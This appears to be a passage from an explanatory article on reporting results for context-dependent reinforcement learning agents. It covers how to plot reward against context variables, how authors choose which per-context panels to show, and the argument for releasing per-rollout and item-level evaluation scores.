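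Battery charge is harder to plot because the agent influences it. Suppose a cautious robot seldom lets its charge fall below 20%, while a wasteful one often does. If a researcher groups the robots' rewards by current charge, their scores at 20% come from different situations, perhaps a long delivery for one and a short trip for the other. Plotting rewards against the charge at the start of the episode makes the comparison fair, because the researcher can set that charge to the same value for both robots.

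Biedenkapp also wants research to include contexts that are not physical quantities, such as an agent's role in a team or a country's traffic laws. Many of these have no numerical order, so they need bars or separate panels rather than a curve.

### Favourable panels and released scores

A paper with many tasks and settings can have far more plots than fit in its main text, so its writers choose which ones readers see first. Prasanna and colleagues ran twelve experiments and put the per-context plot for one of them, CartPole with images and varying pole length, in the main text. They call this result representative. Their method also has its largest extrapolation lead over both the concatenation agent and the context-blind agent in this experiment. Readers can check the choice against the plots for the other experiments in the appendix.

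Benad and colleagues publish heatmaps for six of the 14 tasks in their main results. They also use these six tasks to test variations of their method, so the choice may have had nothing to do with how the heatmaps look. But they report only averages for the other eight. In one of those, which uses a running robot called Cheetah, the concatenation agent has a higher eval-out score than DMA*-SH (279 to 252), and readers can't see which leg lengths or motor settings account for the difference.

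Selecting which panels to show can also make a new method look better than an old one when the two are equally good. Suppose the new method has a 5% chance of a convincing lead by luck in each of twelve independent experiments. The chance of at least one such lead is then 46%. Choosing the panels before seeing the results would prevent this.

Releasing every score lets readers draw the missing panels themselves. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) objects to the reliance on aggregate scores across AI research. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Rethinking how we report AI research*, it recommends publishing a model's results on every test instance so that outsiders can analyse them. In VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*, Burnell gives the example of a language model that scores in the 90th percentile on the bar exam. Someone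 who wants to use it for legal work would also need to know which questions it got wrong, in case they are important or common.

A later position paper, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, makes the same demand and shows that it is practical with an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 test items. Files for context studies would be much smaller. Benad and colleagues' main experiment, for example, produced 84,000 returns per agent across the three context sets. A file with one row per rollout, listing the task, context values, run and return, would let readers change the bins and colours, separate the runs and compute their own intervals. It would not help with untested contexts or with runs the researchers left out.
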